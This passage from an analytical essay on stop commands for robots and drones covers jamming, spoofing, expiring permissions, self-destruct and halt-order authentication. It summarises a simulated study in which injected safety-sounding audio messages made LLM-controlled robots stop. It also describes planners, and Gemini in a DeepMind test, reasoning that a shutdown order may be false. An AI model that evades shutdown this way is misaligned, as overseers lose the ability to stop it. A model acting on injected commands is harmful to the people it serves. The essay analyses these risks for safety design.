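The harm done by stopping a robot depends on what it is carrying. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a robot that travelled about 12 kilometres each way near Pokrovsk in March 2026 to fetch a wounded soldier. A drone hit it and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. If the robot had shut down for good when it lost contact, the army would have lost a machine on the way out, but on the way back the shutdown would also have left a wounded man in the open. In another case, Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach one trapped soldier before a seventh brought him back.

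Returning home when the signal is lost can save a robot from an ordinary radio fault, but an enemy can exploit this behavior. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed a Ukrainian officer whose unit jams Russian drones. Some of the drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Those that turn back head forward again when the jamming stops, so the unit can switch the jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel.

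Suppose the patrol robot is driving back towards the medics and jamming blocks the operator's halt order. If the robot is programmed to return or continue when it loses contact, it will keep driving towards them. Only stopping protects the medics, but it leaves the robot under fire.

### Drones that carry on alone

Both sides in Ukraine have been building attack drones that continue without their operators. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks. Ukraine's security service, quoted by Janes, said some lost signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route. Their warheads went off automatically when the drones reached their designated targets.

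Many Ukrainian drones now have a function called target lock, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The operator picks a target, and the drone follows it and steers into it even if the link fails. The function also helps when there is no jamming, since a drone called the Hornet can lose its satellite link during a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive.

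Autonomous navigation appears to have a large military benefit. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar estimates that it makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. Breaking Defense (2025) reports the increase as 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. Some of the gain comes from needing less pilot skill, so the figures don't isolate the effect of jamming. They also don't measure how often an operator would have called off an attack if the link had worked.

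*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, was cautious about how far this technology had developed, but it described drones that could already home in on a target after losing contact with their operators. As of August 2026, a person still chose the target for Ukrainian drones of this kind. But that person can't cancel the attack after the link fails, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

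An attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 illustrates another possible harm from jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that the city's jammers blocked satellite navigation and radio control, so Russian drones were using their own guidance and hitting essentially anywhere. He inferred this from where the drones struck. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, and that the mayor counted nine dead and 47 injured. The jamming may have protected the intended targets, so Beskrestnov's explanation doesn't show that fewer people would have died without it.

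Jamming satellite signals also has less effect than it used to. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian drones can navigate by stored images of the terrain. On the ground, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Its crew had scanned the route beforehand and was free to watch for mines and enemy drones. A robot that steers itself can still have a stop command, which the crew can use while the link works.

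### Permissions that expire

Designers can also have the operator regularly renew the robot's permission to continue, so that the robot stops when the permission runs out. A jammer can block a stop command, but blocking the renewals also makes the robot stop.

Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets users of the robot dog Spot set a series of such deadlines. In the company's example, if no check-in arrives, the robot records the event after 10 seconds, starts to return after 15, cuts its motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. At 1 metre per second, it would have time to walk back only about 10 metres before its motors lost power. If the robot gets back into radio range and a check-in arrives, the timer resets.

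Choosing the deadline is harder than it looks. Suppose the patrol robot's link drops out 30 times a night for an average of 20 seconds, and the lengths of the dropouts follow an exponential distribution. The share that lasts longer than T seconds is then e^(−T/20). At 3 metres per second, the robot would behave as follows:

| Permission lasts | Unwanted stops per night | Farthest it can drive without contact |
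|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 11 | 60 metres |
| 60 seconds | about 1.5 | 180 metres |
| 120 seconds | about 0.07 | 360 metres |

If the medics are 50 metres away, even the shortest of these deadlines is too long. An enemy can also trigger a stop under all three by jamming the link for more than two minutes. A minute may be a reasonable compromise for a farm robot, whose link drops out because of hills and trees.

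The planner must also be unable to change an expiring permission. Programs that connect to Spot can add or remove these deadlines at any time, and the robot doesn't need to have any. A planner with that access could delete its own deadline. Spot's separate software stop has one connection that the robot's firmware verifies, which is harder for a planner to interfere with. But Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours) on that connection, so the protection still depends on somebody choosing a sensible timeout.

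### When the order is false

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk that the unit sends Russian drones false commands while pretending to be their original operator. For a time, the unit could make a drone disconnect from its controller and fall to the ground. Thomas Withington, an analyst of electronic warfare, said in the same article that "any advantage you get is temporary".

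Forged stop commands have also disrupted civilian trains. One night in late August 2023, somebody transmitted an emergency stop signal to trains near Szczecin in Poland. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* reports that more than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30 and that traffic resumed at around 02:00. More false signals stopped trains elsewhere in the country the next day. A Polish audit, *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, lists disruption from unauthorised stop signals between 2020 and 2023.

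The railway's radio system had no encryption or authentication, according to Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*. That made the stop signal easy to forge, but it also let a railway worker who saw danger stop nearby trains without looking up a code. The railway could accept some false alarms because a stopped train stays on its rails. A forged command to cut a drone's motors is harder for its owner to accept because the drone would fall.

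A robot can confirm that a link is working without knowing who is at the other end. Spot's check-ins, for example, include a numerical challenge that any program can answer by applying a fixed rule. The robot needs a separate login system to identify who is responding.

### Robots that stop when they hear a warning

A robot controlled by a language model may accept stop commands in ordinary speech from anyone within earshot. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. The researchers simulated a household robot, put four different models in control of it, and added short, safety-sounding messages to the transcript of what it heard. The messages contained no harmful request and only had to resemble a warning that the robot should take seriously.

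A robot instructed to trust what it heard stopped for the most effective false messages in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. The researchers then tried six other sets of instructions. One set, which told the models to treat all audio as unreliable, cut the average stopping rate from about 68% to 12%, but the models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model rarely stopped outright under these instructions but interrupted its work in 98% of trials, usually to acknowledge the message. It often interrupted its work without a false message too, so the attack accounts for only part of that figure.

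Better instructions can't always help a model tell a real warning from a false one, because the two may consist of the same words. One set of instructions required the models to obey only registered voices, but a model that receives only a transcript can't identify the voice. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the message outside the language model, for example by verifying the voice before the text reaches it. They didn't test such checks, and they ran all their trials in simulation.

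### The drone that landed in Iran

An enemy can also deceive the robot's navigation without interfering with its commands. Iran says it captured an American RQ-170 drone this way. The United States lost control of the drone in early December 2011, and Iran showed a largely undamaged aircraft on television. President Obama acknowledged the loss and asked for the drone back.

The story of the deception comes from an unnamed Iranian engineer interviewed in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. In this account, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. They then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran when its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the landing damaged the drone's underside because the two places differed in altitude by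 a few metres. This method wouldn't have required the Iranians to break the codes protecting the operator's commands.

American officials blamed a malfunction, and one called Iran's claim to have hijacked the drone through its GPS "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack ridiculous official says*. Western experts told the Christian Science Monitor that such a deception was plausible. But some aeronautical engineers objected that the drone, an RQ-170, relied mainly on inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, without satellites. The Aviationist, a specialist site, wrote in *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) that Iran's description did not solve the mystery.

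Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, reasoned that the drone's failsafes must have failed, since otherwise it would have returned home. If the Iranian engineer is right, the return routine worked and took the drone to the wrong place. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

False satellite navigation signals can misdirect some drones. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas used them to make a small civilian helicopter drone descend. Military signals are harder to imitate because they are encrypted. Authenticating the operator's commands does not prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker forges navigation signals rather than commands.

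### When the enemy has the controls

If enemy soldiers capture a control station that is still logged in, the commands they send from it will pass every technical check, because nothing in the messages shows that the wrong person is sending them.

The case for obeying a stop command at once is strongest when an enemy may be sending it from a captured station, at least for a ground robot, because a halt is one of the least harmful things the enemy could order. The enemy could also drive the robot across the front line or, if it is armed, turn its gun on its owners. Designers can therefore require little proof that a stop command is genuine, and much more before the robot moves again or fires. For example, any operator might be able to halt the patrol robot, while restarting it would also take a code from headquarters, so the enemy could immobilise the robot but not use it.

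That asymmetry no longer holds when stopping is itself dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a missile-defense battery that stops leaves its camp exposed. An enemy also gains more from a command that stops many machines at once than from one that stops a single machine. Owners can limit how many robots each station controls, have its keys expire every few hours, and cancel those keys as soon as someone reports the station missing.

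Letting more people order a stop gives attackers more credentials to steal. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some American proposals for AI kill switches would let government officials order their use. They advise policymakers to work out in advance who controls each switch, how to contact that person and how to verify the result. Whoever operates the switch would also need a way to confirm that the order came from an official.

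### Machines meant to destroy themselves

Sometimes the owner would rather lose a robot completely than let an enemy study it. Since 1999 the Pentagon has had a policy of using anti-tamper measures in weapons to make their technology harder to extract or copy. A robot might have a sealed case that detects drilling, or a chip that stops working when someone removes it.

Erasing data is less drastic than destroying the machine. If the robot encrypts its recordings, it only has to delete a short key to make them unreadable, which takes a fraction of a second. But this doesn't hide its sensors, shape or materials. A crewed aircraft has people aboard who can try to destroy sensitive equipment. When an American EP-3 surveillance plane made an emergency landing on China's Hainan island in April 2001, its crew tried to destroy equipment and data by hand but didn't finish.

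If a robot erases the key it uses to recognise its operator, it can no longer verify a halt order. It should therefore come to rest and cut its motor power before it erases anything.

Explosives also protect the hardware, but they endanger anyone nearby. After the trucks launched their drones at Russian air bases in June 2025, the trailers blew themselves up. Autonomy Global's *How Do You Stop a Spider’s Web of Drones?* says this was meant to erase evidence of the technology and tactics. Local Russian drivers had taken the trailers to the launch points without knowing what was inside, according to a commentary from NIDS, Japan's defence research institute. Ukraine lost nothing by destroying the trailers because they had finished their job, but the explosions could have killed a nearby driver.

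Choosing what should trigger a self-destruct is difficult. Jamming could set off one that responds to lost contact, and one that depends on location may fail if it is given a false location. If Iran's account of the RQ-170 is right, a charge set to explode outside friendly territory would not have gone off, because the drone's navigation system placed it at its own base. The engineer said the Iranians who recovered the drone knew it might destroy itself but were too excited to stay away.

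The robot's planner is also poorly suited to deciding when the robot should destroy itself. Suppose designers give the patrol robot a penalty of 50 for destruction and 200 for capture. It then scores better by blowing itself up whenever it estimates the chance of capture at more than 25%. If friendly soldiers come to tow it away in the dark and the planner mistakes them for enemies, it could kill them. A high damage penalty creates the reverse problem, because the robot can then score better by avoiding an order to destroy itself, even when its owner needs it to obey.

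### Should the robot decide whether to obey?

A designer could let the robot weigh two possible mistakes when a halt order arrives. One is to ignore a genuine order, and the other is to obey a false one. If p is the chance that the order is genuine, H the harm of ignoring a genuine order and C the cost of losing the robot to a false one, the robot obeys when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the harm from ignoring a genuine stop order (H) is 100 and the harm from obeying a fake one (C) is 300. If the order is 90% likely to be genuine, the expected harm is 90 from ignoring it and 30 from obeying it, so the robot halts. If the order is only 20% likely to be genuine, the expected harms are 20 and 240, so the robot carries on. They are equal when the probability that the order is genuine (p) is 75%.

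However, H is hardest to estimate when it matters most. If two medics are in the ditch, H might be 2,700, and the robot should obey any order with more than a 10% chance of being genuine. But if only the operator knows about the medics, the robot would use 100 for H and ignore an order that it judged 50% likely to be genuine, although obeying would save two lives.

An enemy can also distort the robot's estimate of p. Suppose the robot judges orders by their timing and signal strength, and that 99% of genuine orders and 5% of forged ones pass the test. If genuine and forged orders are equally common, an order that passes is about 95% likely to be genuine. If the enemy sends 20 forgeries for every genuine order, that figure falls to about 50%. The robot then ignores genuine orders too, so the enemy has disabled the stop command without jamming it.

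The main objection is that allowing a robot to make this judgement also allows it to disobey. C includes the robot's own survival, and if an engineer doubles C to 600 to protect an expensive sensor, the robot needs to be about 86% sure before it halts. A planner that scores higher by staying on also scores higher whenever it concludes that an order is false, so training could reward that conclusion. Language models can already produce such reasoning. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini wrote that a shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

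Safety engineers would answer that a component outside the planner should authenticate orders. The operator's controller can attach a code to each order, calculated from the order, a running counter and a secret key. A small receiver on the robot repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the receiver cuts the motor power directly and notifies the planner only afterwards. With a 64-bit code, a random guess has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of succeeding, so p is close to 1 for any order that passes, unless somebody has stolen the key. The counter keeps an enemy from reusing a recorded halt order.

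The designers still have to weigh H against C, but they do it before the mission, when they can consult the commander and test the result. They might decide that a ground robot should halt on any valid code, and that a drone over a town should land instead of cutting its motors.

Authentication can also prevent the right person from stopping the robot. A key may expire overnight, or the only soldier who has one may be wounded. A stop button on the robot that needs no code covers some of these cases. An enemy could press it too, but an enemy close enough to do so can usually disable a ground robot anyway. Other cases are covered if the robot needs regularly renewed permission to keep operating. If the patrol operator's key expires at midnight, the receiver will reject a halt order, but it will also reject the next renewal, so the robot will stop when its last permission expires.
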